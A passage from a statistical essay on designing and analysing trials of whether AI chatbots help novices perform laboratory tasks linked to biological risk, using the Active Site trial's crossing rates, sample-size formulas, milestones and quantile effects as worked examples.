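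Researchers who move a threshold after a study might pick the one that gives the answer they want. The team moved this one before unblinding, so it could not have picked a threshold to favour either arm. This protects the comparison between the arms, but not the crossing rates themselves. Lowering a threshold can only increase the number of successes in each arm or leave it unchanged, and staff who have measured the samples may have a good idea of how many people would pass at each level. Using the control arm's rate to estimate how many people could already do the task therefore depends on the new threshold being the right one.

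The new threshold is also a form of expert parity. It shows whether novices could match the staff using the materials supplied, which may not be the same as producing enough virus for a given purpose. Teams can avoid much of this trouble by having trained staff attempt every task with the same materials as the participants before the trial begins. If a team still has to change a criterion, it should give the date and the reason, state who knew what at the time, and report how many people passed under each version.

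### Reporting several thresholds

The ten-person table at the start of this report shows how much can depend on a single threshold. The marks below are the same as in that table, and only the pass mark changes.

| Pass mark | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 50 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 60 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 65 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 70 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

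At a pass mark of 60, AI more than doubles the number of people who pass. At 65 it makes no difference, and at 70 it halves the number. A reader who saw only one row of the table could not tell that the effect depends on the pass mark.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Active Site trial. For cloning, more people reached the milestone in the AI arm than in the control arm (22 to 18), but fewer fully succeeded (12 to 14). Chance could easily produce either gap.

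A team should report the crossing rate at several thresholds, including one clearly too easy and one close to what trained people achieve. It should name the main threshold before the trial starts, because with enough thresholds, one will probably show a gap by chance. It should also publish the underlying measurements where that is safe, so that readers who disagree about the threshold can apply their own.

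Developers also need a threshold for the crossing rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for leaving it unclear whether its High level means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If AI enabled 0.01% of novices to do a task that none could do before, an AI arm of 77 people would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one success. A trial the size of Active Site's therefore couldn't rule out such an effect, even though 0.01% of a large population is still a lot of people.

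### Do experts become dangerous first?

Some critics think novices are the wrong population to test. People with training know what to ask an AI system and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that untrained people can complete a dangerous project, trained people may have had the same help for a year or more. Developers who wait for novices to succeed before adding safeguards will act too late.

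The people most worth worrying about may be those who know part of what they need and are stuck on the rest. The history of biological attacks gives this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science and also tried to make biological weapons. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a United States Army laboratory.

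Hong and colleagues offer some support for the claim about who benefits first. They suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise incorrect answers or ask useful follow-up questions. This, they suggest, may explain why their results were less impressive than those of studies that paired AI with trained researchers. They did not test this, since their trial had no trained participants.

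The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If the wish to kill large numbers of people is equally rare in both groups, and there are a thousand times as many novices, then about a thousand times as many novices as experts have that wish. Enabling those novices also creates a separate route to harm, which would exist even if no expert ever misused an AI system.

The normal curve from the previous section shows that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a million novices and 10,000 people with some training, whose average skill is 1.5 standard deviations higher. The threshold for the task is 5 standard deviations above the novices' average, so without AI about two of the trained people can do it and probably none of the novices. Now suppose AI raises everyone's skill by the same amount.

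| Gain from AI | Newly able novices (of 1,000,000) | Newly able people with some training (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 31 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 232 | 225 |
| 2.0 | 1,350 | 666 |

When the gain is small, most of the newly able people have some training, as the critics expect. As the gain grows, novices overtake them because there are so many more novices. A study of novices alone would therefore give a late warning, but it would eventually be measuring the larger group. Novices overtake trained people later if trained people gain more from the same AI system than novices do, and sooner if the task is easier. For an easier task, with a threshold of 3, newly able novices outnumber newly able trained people by about five to one even when the gain is only 0.5.

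OpenAI's two levels roughly follow this pattern. The High level concerns novices and known threats. The higher level, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat without human intervention. People who want to make a known threat, and who have more training than the Active Site trial allowed but are not yet experts, fall between the two levels, though OpenAI's broad definition of a novice would cover many of them.

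Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now. Experts differ widely in what they already know, so chance can easily put the better ones in one arm of a trial. One solution is for each expert to do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them using AI first. Each person then serves as their own comparison, although what they learn from the first task may help them with the second, and researchers have to find two equally difficult tasks.

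A cheaper way to study people with some training is to add them to the next novice trial. The team could recruit a second group with, say, six months of laboratory experience, randomly assign them in the same way, and give them the same tasks and thresholds. If the critics are right, AI should raise this group's crossing rate before it raises the novices'. Righetti also argues that developers should build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to develop, and that advice holds whichever group crosses first.

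## Estimating the share who cross the threshold

After choosing its novices and threshold, a team has to decide how many people to recruit. With too few, even a large rise in the crossing rate may be hard to distinguish from chance. The right number depends on how much AI changes the crossing rate, which nobody knows in advance, and on how often novices succeed without AI, which the Active Site team misjudged.

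### How many people a trial needs

A team first chooses its error rates. It usually accepts a 5% chance of finding an effect when AI has none, and sets power at 80%, which means a 20% chance of missing an effect of the expected size. A one-sided test looks only for improvement, so the full 5% is the chance of falsely finding a gain.

Let *p*₁ be the crossing rate in the control arm and *p*₂ the rate in the AI arm. The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

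*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and the square of their sum is 6.18. The term in square brackets measures how much a pass rate varies by chance from one sample to another. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a team needs about four times as many people to detect a gap half as large.

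In Case A, where everyone gains 0.3 standard deviations, the crossing rate rises from 2.28% to 4.46%. The term in brackets is 0.0648 and the squared gap is 0.000476, so the team needs about 842 people per arm. To detect the change in the mean instead, the team replaces the term in brackets with the sum of the score variances in the two arms, 1 + 1, and uses the gap of 0.3. The result is 6.18 × 2 ÷ 0.09, or about 137 people per arm.

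In Case B, by contrast, where a random 5% of people gain 2, the change in the crossing rate is easier to detect than the change in the mean. It takes about 720 people per arm, while the change in the mean takes about 1,350 because the mean rises by only 0.1 and scores in the AI arm are slightly more spread out, with a variance of 1.19.

The number of people needed per arm also depends on where the threshold is set. The table gives this number with power and significance level held constant.

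| What the team compares | Case A: everyone gains 0.3 | Case B: a random 5% gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 137 | 1,350 |
| Share above 0 | 216 | 5,400 |
| Share above 1 | 282 | 1,500 |
| Share above 2 | 842 | 720 |
| Share above 3 | 6,600 | 1,050 |

The formula is rough in the bottom row, particularly for Case B, because a no-AI arm of 1,050 people would contain only one or two successes.

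When everyone gains a little (Case A), the mean always needs fewer participants than a crossing rate, and the number a crossing rate needs climbs steeply as the task gets harder. When a few people gain a lot (Case B), their gains are hard to detect in the mean because of the ordinary variation among everyone else. A high threshold detects them more easily because hardly anyone else is past it. A team that expects Case A and uses the mean will therefore be badly underpowered if AI works like Case B. Power alone is also a poor reason to choose an endpoint. The mean works best in Case C, where the bottom half rises to the median but nobody new can do the task. About 52 people per arm are enough to detect that change in the mean, even though the danger hasn't changed.

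### The case against pass and fail

Many statisticians would object in principle to a crossing rate because it reduces a measurement to two categories. They call this dichotomizing and regard it as discarding data.

Altman and Royston (2006) made the standard case against splitting continuous variables in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*. They pointed out that splitting a variable at its median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data. The table shows a similar loss. At a threshold of 0, which is the median, Case A takes 216 people instead of 137, so splitting is like discarding a little over a third of the sample. Altman and Royston also objected that a cut treats two people with nearly the same value as very different if they fall on either side of it, and that researchers who try several cuts and keep the best one will find effects that aren't there. They were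 writing mostly about patient characteristics such as age, but these objections apply to outcomes too.

The statistician Stephen Senn raised a further objection in *Individual response to treatment: is it a valid assumption?* (2004). Drug trials often include a "responder analysis", which counts the patients who improve by some fixed amount, for example those whose depression score halves. Senn argued that such counts tempt people to believe that a drug works for some patients and not others, which the trial can't show. Someone who improves on the drug might have improved without it, and might not improve if given it again.

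In Case A, the AI system helps everybody by exactly the same amount. The crossing rate rises by about 2 percentage points because about 2% of people had been just short of the threshold. A reader of an uplift trial with this result could easily mistakenly conclude that the system helped only those 2% and was useless to the other 98%.

Both objections are right about what dichotomizing loses, and a team that wants to know whether AI has any effect on novices' performance should take them seriously. They have less force when the question is how many people can do a harmful task, because that is a count of people past a threshold. A team that reports only the mean gets a more precise estimate, but of a different quantity. Senn's argument doesn't undermine the count either, because a government that wants to know whether 200 or 400 people in 10,000 can do something doesn't need to know which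 of them can do it only with AI's help.

The objections also weaken when the cutoff marks a real difference in outcome. A culture that dies before the next step can't be used for that step, however well the person looked after it until then. A blood pressure cutoff of 140, by contrast, is a convention, because a patient at 139 is in almost the same danger as one at 141. Most laboratory thresholds fall somewhere between these two. Active Site's team later lowered its numerical criterion for virus production to a fifth of the original value, so the criterion was at least partly a convention, and Altman and Royston's objection applies to it.

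As a compromise, a team can estimate the mean and spread in each arm, assume a normal curve, and calculate the crossing rate from them. This recovers most of the lost power and still estimates how many people cross the threshold. But the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed curve. In Case B, a team that assumed an unchanged curve would miss three quarters of the newly able people. I would trust the method for a threshold in the middle of the scores, where the team can check the curve against its own data, but not for one that only two people in a hundred reach.

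Active Site had no such option for its primary endpoint, because the three core tasks were measured in different units. There was no natural scale for averaging one person's results, such as a cell count and a DNA sequence.

### What the trial planned and what it found

Hong and colleagues planned for a large effect on tasks that many people could do. They assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would succeed at all three core tasks. They wanted 90% power, which replaces the 0.84 in the formula with 1.28. The formula then gives 72 people per arm, close to the 75 they calculated. They aimed to enrol 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

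AI helped more with cell culture than with molecular cloning, the reverse of what they had expected. They had predicted that AI would help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and least with cell culture, raising it from 53% to 58%. This was a reasonable guess, since cloning involves a lot of planning on a computer and cell culture depends on manual skill.

Five of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, P = 0.759).

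The preregistration specified a z-test, which treats the difference between two pass rates as normally distributed. That approximation works well with dozens of successes but badly with nine, so the team switched to Fisher's exact test in its analysis plan, which it finished before anyone learned who had been in which arm.

The exact test needs no curve. Nine people succeeded, four of them in the AI arm. If AI made no difference, the same nine would have succeeded in either arm, and only random assignment determined which arm each was in. Since the arms were almost the same size, this is much like tossing a coin nine times. The P value, 75.9%, is the chance that at least four of the nine would be assigned to the AI arm. Four is about what coin tosses would produce, so the result is no evidence that AI helped.

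The result isn't evidence of harm either, since four or fewer of the nine would land in the AI arm about 49% of the time if AI had no effect. The team chose a one-sided test because it was looking for uplift, so the published P value couldn't have shown harm.

By the same method, with nine successes in total, seven or more would land in the AI arm by luck about 9% of the time, and eight or more about 2% of the time. The AI arm would therefore have needed at least eight of the nine for a significant result. If the control arm had still had five successes, the AI arm would have needed 13.

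The 95% interval gives the range of true risk ratios compatible with the observed counts at the 5% level, whereas a P value doesn't give the size of the effect. If many teams ran trials like this one and calculated intervals the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 means that the counts are compatible with an AI system that cuts the number of successful novices to about a quarter, and also with one that multiplies it by about 2.6.

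### Which effects the result excludes

The table compares the plan with the outcome. Hong and colleagues published the intervals for the difference and the ratio. The other two come from applying the Wilson interval, which they used for single arms, to the counts.

| | Planned | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing rate, internet only | 18.8% | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% |
| Crossing rate, internet plus AI | 40.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% |
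| Difference, in percentage points | 21.6 | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Risk ratio | 2.15 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The trial was designed to detect an effect that can be stated as a gain of 21.6 percentage points or as a risk ratio of 2.15. The results clearly rule out the gain, since the upper end of the interval is 6.9 points. They also rule out the possibility that two in five of these novices could do the three tasks within eight weeks with help from mid-2025 models. They don't rule out the risk ratio, which is well inside its interval. AI could have doubled the number of people able to do the tasks, from a much lower starting point than the team expected, and the trial would quite likely have missed it.

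The result was still informative because opinions beforehand varied widely. The experts and superforecasters the team surveyed expected 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the 27% is also far outside the interval. Someone who believed in 2025 that a chatbot would enable a quarter of undergraduates to do all this had good reason to change their mind.

The trial was very unlikely to detect a modest rise in a rare ability. A gain of 6.9 percentage points is 690 more people in every 10,000, about three times as many as in Case A or Case B. If Case A had been true, with 2.3% of the control arm and 4.5% of the AI arm able to do the task, a trial of this size analysed with the exact test would have found a significant result about 7% of the time.

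Hong and colleagues made a similar point by calculating the trial's actual power, given the control arm's low success rate. They used odds ratios, where the odds of success are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail. The control arm's odds were 5 to 71. Doubling them gives 10 to 71, a crossing rate of 12.3%, and tripling them gives 15 to 71, or 17.4%. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling and 73% to detect a tripling.

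A rough recalculation with the exact test, which is cautious when successes are few, gives lower figures of about 24% and 59%. By either set of figures, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds more than half the time.

Statisticians criticize power calculations done after a trial because researchers often plug in the effect they observed, which only restates the P value. Hong and colleagues avoided this by taking only the control rate from the data and choosing the effects themselves. Their calculation is best read as advice about the next trial. To detect a doubling of the crossing rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 250 people per arm at 80% power and about 350 at 90%.

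### The separate tasks

More people succeeded at each single task than at all three, so the single-task comparisons provide more information. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | Internet plus AI (of 77) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
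| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

None of the differences is significant at the 5% level. The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI arm succeeding against 55.3% of the control arm. The largest risk ratio, 1.58 for RNA quantification, comes from only eight successes against five, and its interval runs from about 0.5 to more than 4. Cell culture has a smaller ratio but the strongest evidence, because more than half the people in each arm succeeded, which gave dozens of successes per arm.

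The interval for cell culture barely includes 1, so the data are only just consistent with no effect. I think AI probably did help people with cell culture. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. The eleven extra successes are useful evidence about what mid-2025 models could help with, although they did not increase the number of people who could do all three tasks.

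The difference in success at cell culture becomes statistically significant if one counts only people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of these, 51 of 64 in the AI arm (79.7%) and 40 of 64 in the control arm (62.5%) succeeded, with a P value of 0.025. This is weaker evidence than the result for all participants, because access to AI may affect who keeps coming, so the 13 people excluded from the AI arm may have differed from the 12 excluded from the control arm. A blinded committee judged attendance, so nobody could choose exclusions to suit the result, but access to AI could still have affected who attended.

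Putting a few excluded people back could change the result. Two of the excluded people in each arm had succeeded at cell culture before they stopped or fell short on attendance, so the exclusions removed 10 failures from the control arm and 11 from the AI arm. Three of those 11 might have given up because the chatbot's wrong answers discouraged them, when with only the internet they would have kept coming and still failed. Putting those three back would make the AI arm's rate 51 out of 67, or 76%, and raise the P value to about 0.07. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but the analysis of all 153 people doesn't depend on the answer.

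The team also tested four single tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would be significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time. Hong and colleagues argue that each task reflects a distinct skill and that an adjustment would have been too strict. That is a fair defence of testing each task at 5%, but it is less help in judging one small P value picked from the list. Including the analysis of full attenders doubles the number of tests to eight.

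### Pooling the tasks

Four of the five comparisons went in the same direction, which suggests a real effect that is too small to detect in any single task. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The interval for the primary endpoint also has an upper end of 2.62, but it comes from a different calculation and describes a different quantity.

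The model gives each participant a level of skill that carries over from task to task, and gives each task a level of difficulty and its own effect of AI. It assumes that the five effects come from one distribution, scattered around a common average. This allows partial pooling: a task with few successes provides little information about its own effect, so the model pulls its estimate towards the average of the others. The 1.42 is the model's prediction for the effect on a new task, drawn from the same distribution.

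This is a Bayesian credible interval, so it can be read the way people usually want to read a confidence interval. Given the model and the team's starting assumptions, the true ratio for a typical task has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62. A different model or different assumptions could give a different interval.

The most important assumption is that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimate for another. Cell culture and pipetting supply most of the successes, so they strongly influence an estimate that is meant to cover harder tasks too. Yet the participants' chat records suggest that the models gave usable instructions for cell culture and poor ones for cloning. Someone who thinks that AI helps with some kinds of task and not others should be reluctant to let a good result on one kind raise the estimate for the other. Five tasks are too few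 to determine how much the effects vary.

The team compared how well four versions of the model predicted held-out data. Allowing for individual skill improved the score by more than 50 points. Of the two versions that did so, the one that pooled the tasks scored only 1.8 points higher than the one that kept them separate. The data therefore strongly support the idea that some people are better at laboratory work, but they provide almost no evidence on whether pooling is justified. The overall estimates were similar across all four versions, though the estimates for individual tasks differed.

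The estimate also depends on the model's use of odds, because the same odds ratio gives a smaller risk ratio on an easy task than on a hard one. The cell culture result amounts to an odds ratio of about 1.8, which is a risk ratio of 1.25 on that task, where more than half the control arm succeeded. The same odds ratio gives a risk ratio of 1.7 on a task that 6.6% of people can do. Nobody has shown that the odds ratio stays the same on harder tasks.

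The same model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This seems to be the source of the range from 0.69 to 2.4 that Active Site gives in its public summary as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice. The trial has therefore produced two ratios for the same endpoint: 0.79 from a plain count of nine people, and 1.32 from a prediction based on everything all 153 people did.

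I find the higher estimate more believable as a guess about what mid-2025 models could do, because a count of four people against five gives hardly any information. But the higher estimate depends on a statistical model chosen after the results were in, so a developer who has to justify a decision in public would be right to quote the count first.

Hong and colleagues say that the ceiling of 2.62 for a typical task probably rules out larger effects. If the model is right, it does so for one task, but it doesn't put the same limit on the number of people who can finish a project. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks, it would multiply the success rate for completing all three by about 2.9. The model's estimate for the actual chain of tasks is lower because the chain includes cloning, where AI seems not to have helped.

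### Repeating the trial with newer models

No team appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, although Active Site has committed to repeating the trial. The closest study is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio re-examined the 2025 records. They used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what the AI arm did during the cloning task.

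The original analysis recorded that 60 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. By their count, 29 people made a final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41% at the practical step, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

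This doesn't show that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. People who ended up with the right plan were probably more careful or knowledgeable than people who didn't, and they may also have been better at the bench. If the two groups were no different, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. The true number is presumably between 12 and 25, but the reanalysis can't show where.

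Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. This is plausible, and a better reason to repeat the trial than the passage of time, since cloning was one of the two tasks, along with virus production, that kept the crossing rate for the whole chain low. But answering the questions that participants asked in 2025 is easier than guiding a new group of novices through eight weeks of work, and only a trial can show whether better answers lead to more successes.

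A repeat of the 2025 trial could detect a large effect without being any larger. Righetti's METR post gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result with clear implications for policy. By the formula, detecting such a gain against a control rate of 6.6% would take about 63 people per arm, fewer than the 2025 trial had. If a repeat of the same size as that trial found no effect, it would be fairly good evidence against a gain of 15 points, but weak evidence against a doubling of the control rate, which would take about 500 people in total to detect.

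Cost matters more at that size. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Each added participant would cost less than that, since Righetti says most of the cost is fixed, but nobody has published the variable cost. He estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and says benchmarks lose much of their use within months, once models beat the experts on them. Trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running.

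He suggests two ways to deal with the delay. Developers could run benchmarks on each new model and use regular trials to check what the scores mean in practice. This only makes sense when a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit a model whose weights anyone can download. If evidence were needed constantly, a team could also run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear.

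A continuous trial would also help with the shortage of successes. The control arm does the same thing each time, so after four rounds of the present size a team would have about 300 people without AI and a much more precise estimate of how many novices can do the tasks unaided. It couldn't pool the AI arms, because each would have used different models. To compare a year's AI arm with earlier control arms, it would also need a control arm from that year, since later novices may be better or worse than earlier ones.

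## Measuring progress below the threshold

Nine people in the Active Site trial succeeded at all three core tasks, and the other 144 count as failures on the primary endpoint. Some of them never began cloning, while others built one of the two required plasmids (small rings of DNA) with only a few errors. When almost nobody crosses the threshold, a team can learn more from how far people got and how quickly, provided that getting further has some connection with eventually succeeding.

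### Milestones

The team registered a milestone, or easier criterion, for each task in advance. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Milestone, internet only (of 76) | Milestone, internet plus AI (of 77) | Full success, internet only | Full success, internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
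| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| RNA quantification | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

More people reached the milestone with AI on three of the four tasks, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The lowest P value was 0.084, for RNA quantification.

In virus production, 14 people in the AI arm succeeded, but only 10 reached the supposedly easier milestone. The milestone required getting the DNA into more than a quarter of the cells, which then glowed green. Success depended on how many copies of the viral genome participants produced, and the team lowered only this criterion after the laboratory work. A milestone that people can succeed without reaching doesn't measure partial progress, so a team should check that everyone who passes the hard criterion also passes the easy one.

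Most of the milestones also came late in the work. In the control arm, 58 of 76 people missed the cloning milestone, and that result doesn't distinguish those who nearly reached it from those who never ordered any materials.

### The furthest step reached

Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached, which captures more of this early progress. Cloning has seven steps, from a participant's own report of having begun to two error-free plasmids, and the other tasks have five each. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's public summary, reports that the AI arm was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, which agrees with the paper if the summary leaves out the five steps of RNA quantification.

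If each step were a separate coin toss, 21 or more heads out of 22 would come up about once in 180,000 tries. But anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so a few extra people starting a task can put an arm ahead at every later step. The trial's four tasks are closer to four tosses, which would all come up heads one time in sixteen. Even four overstates the number of independent comparisons, because the same people did all the tasks and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. The AI arm's lead in cell culture therefore also gave it more people to start virus production with.

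The first steps also measure something other than skill, because reporting that you have begun a task or asking for materials takes initiative and a rough plan. A chatbot that made people overconfident would make them more likely to do both.

### One odds ratio for every step

To turn the steps into a single estimate for each task, Hong and colleagues fitted a proportional-odds model, a standard method for outcomes that have an order but no natural units. For every step *k*, the model assumes that

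odds of reaching step *k* or beyond with AI = OR × odds of reaching step *k* or beyond without AI

The odds ratio (OR) is the same at every step. If it is 1.5 and half the control arm reaches a step (odds of 1), the model's prediction is that 60% of the AI arm will reach it (odds of 1.5). If only 10% of the control arm reaches a step, the prediction for the AI arm is about 14%. The model uses only the order of the steps, so nobody has to decide whether moving from step 2 to 3 is worth as much as moving from step 6 to 7. This avoids the problem with examiners' marks described earlier.

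It also needs far fewer people than a pass rate does. A standard formula for the number per arm, with the same error rates as before, is

*n* = 6 × 6.18 ÷ [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σ*p*³)]

where *p* is the share of participants, averaged over the two arms, whose furthest step is a given one, and the sum runs over all the steps. If AI doubles the odds and people spread evenly over five levels, the formula gives about 80 per arm. If the team records only pass or fail and 6.6% of the control arm pass, it gives about 300.

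Across the four tasks, the estimated probability that AI increased the odds of getting further ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. These figures measure confidence in the direction of the effect, not its size. They also depend on the model's starting assumptions, though Hong and colleagues chose weak ones. A probability of 81% leaves about one chance in five that AI made no difference or held people back.

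The efficiency comes from assuming a single odds ratio, and that assumption fails if AI helps people start a task and then stops helping. This invented example shows such an effect, with 100 people in each arm.

| Share reaching | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Step 2 | 50% | 65% |
| Step 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Step 4 (finished) | 10% | 10% |

AI helped at the first two steps but did not increase the number of people who finished. The model fits a single odds ratio to all four steps, which would be roughly 1.6. It would estimate that about 8% finish without AI and 12% with it, when the true figure is 10% in both arms. A reader who saw only the odds ratio would believe AI had increased the number of people able to do the task.

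The cloning results hint at this pattern. The odds ratio calculated from the counts is about 1.3 in favour of AI at the milestone and about 0.8 at the final step. Yet the model gives at least an 81% probability that AI helped with each task, including cloning. With only 26 completed clonings in the trial, the data can't establish that the odds ratio really changed at the end. A team can relax the assumption by giving each step its own odds ratio, but the estimate for the last step will then rest on the few people who got there, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

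### Time to success

AI's clearest effect in the trial was on how long people took to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues measured this with the restricted mean, which is the average number of days to success up to a cutoff, here about 53 days. Anyone who hadn't succeeded by then is counted as taking 53 days. The control arm averaged 39.3 days and the AI arm 33.3, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1).

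Because failures count as 53 days, the six-day difference reflects both faster and more frequent success. In the arm without AI, 55% of people succeeded and the average was 39.3 days, so those who succeeded took about 28 days on average. The same calculation for the AI arm, where 69% succeeded, gives about 24 days. Successful people were therefore roughly four days faster with AI, and the rest of the difference comes from the extra successes. This estimate ignores the adjustment for people who left early, which assumes they would have gone on like those who stayed.

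People with AI also succeeded at pipetting sooner, after a median of about two days instead of three, and typically needed five attempts instead of eight. The differences in time on the other three tasks were not significant. Participants chose which task to work on each day, so a late success at one task may only mean that someone spent the first weeks on another. Hong and colleagues read the times as a rough sign of overall efficiency.

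Time to success is of little use when few people succeed. For the three core tasks together, the restricted mean time to success was 51.9 days in the control arm and 52.0 in the AI arm, because nearly everyone in both arms did not finish and was counted as taking the full 53 days. A team that wants to use speed as an early sign should time the steps that many people complete.

### Comparing the arms rank by rank

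A quantile treatment effect is the AI arm's score at a given percentile minus the control arm's score at the same percentile. An arm's 10th percentile is the lowest score that at least 10% of its members score at or below. In the first section's invented table of marks, each arm has ten people, so the 10th percentile is the weakest person's mark and the 50th is the fifth-weakest person's.

| Percentile | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Quantile treatment effect |
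|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50th | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60th | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 80th | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| 90th | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| 100th | 95 | 80 | −15 |

The effects at all ten ranks add up to zero, which matches the zero difference in means.

AI can help the weakest person even when the quantile treatment effect at the 10th percentile is zero. Suppose we could observe the same ten people both with and without AI. In one scenario, the person who would have scored 10 without AI also scores 10 with it, and someone who would have scored 50 scores 60. In another, the chatbot raises the first person's score from 10 to 60 but confuses the second, whose score falls from 50 to 10. Everyone else scores the same in both scenarios. The two lists of scores with AI are identical, so every quantile treatment effect is identical too. The effect at the 10th percentile is zero in both scenarios,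 although the weakest person gained 50 points in the second.

The effect at the 10th percentile compares the 10th percentile of people with AI to the 10th percentile of people without it, and different people may hold those two positions. It equals the effect on the people who would have been at the 10th percentile without AI only if AI leaves everyone's rank unchanged. That is a strong assumption in a laboratory trial, because someone with steady hands who asks a chatbot poor questions might rank high without AI and in the middle with it.

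Quantile effects do allow one firm conclusion about individuals. If AI made nobody perform worse, no percentile would fall, except by chance in who was assigned to each arm. The drop at the 90th percentile in the table therefore means that, barring such chance, AI made at least one person perform worse.

The published cell culture results allow a rough version of the same comparison with real data, based on how many times each person successfully moved the cells to fresh containers.

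| Percentile | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | No successful transfer | No successful transfer |
| 30th | No successful transfer | One or two |
| 40th | One or two | All three (success) |
| 50th | All three (success) | All three (success) |

The arms differ between about the 25th and 45th percentiles and match elsewhere. At the 20th percentile, participants in both arms completed no transfers, so by this measure the weakest fifth were no closer to success with AI than without it. These differences could be due to chance, as could the difference in success rates.

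Measuring the lower tail also takes a larger sample. If scores are normally distributed, a team needs about three times as many people to detect a shift in the 10th percentile as to detect the same shift in the mean, because the 10th percentile varies more from sample to sample. If everyone gains 0.3 standard deviations, that means about 400 people per arm instead of 137. In an arm of 77 people, the 10th percentile is the eighth-lowest score.

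### What the average missed in a welfare trial

The best-known demonstration of quantile effects is an economics paper, *What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006). It re-examined a Connecticut experiment that randomly assigned about 4,800 welfare cases to either the old rules or a reform called Jobs First. Under the old rules, benefits shrank as a woman earned more. Under Jobs First, she could keep her full benefit until her earnings reached the poverty line, but only for 21 months unless she obtained an exemption or extension.

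Economic theory predicted gains for some women and losses for others. A woman with no job would have more reason to take one. A woman earning slightly too much to qualify might cut her hours to claim benefits, and one who still depended on them after 21 months would lose them. An average combines these effects.

After the time limit began to take effect, Jobs First raised average income by $14 a quarter (standard error $78), on a base of about $2,700. The reform did affect incomes, though the average alone would suggest otherwise. Quantile effects ranged from a loss of $300 to a gain of $300. They were zero for the lowest 18 percentiles, negative for the next 24, and positive for most of the upper half.

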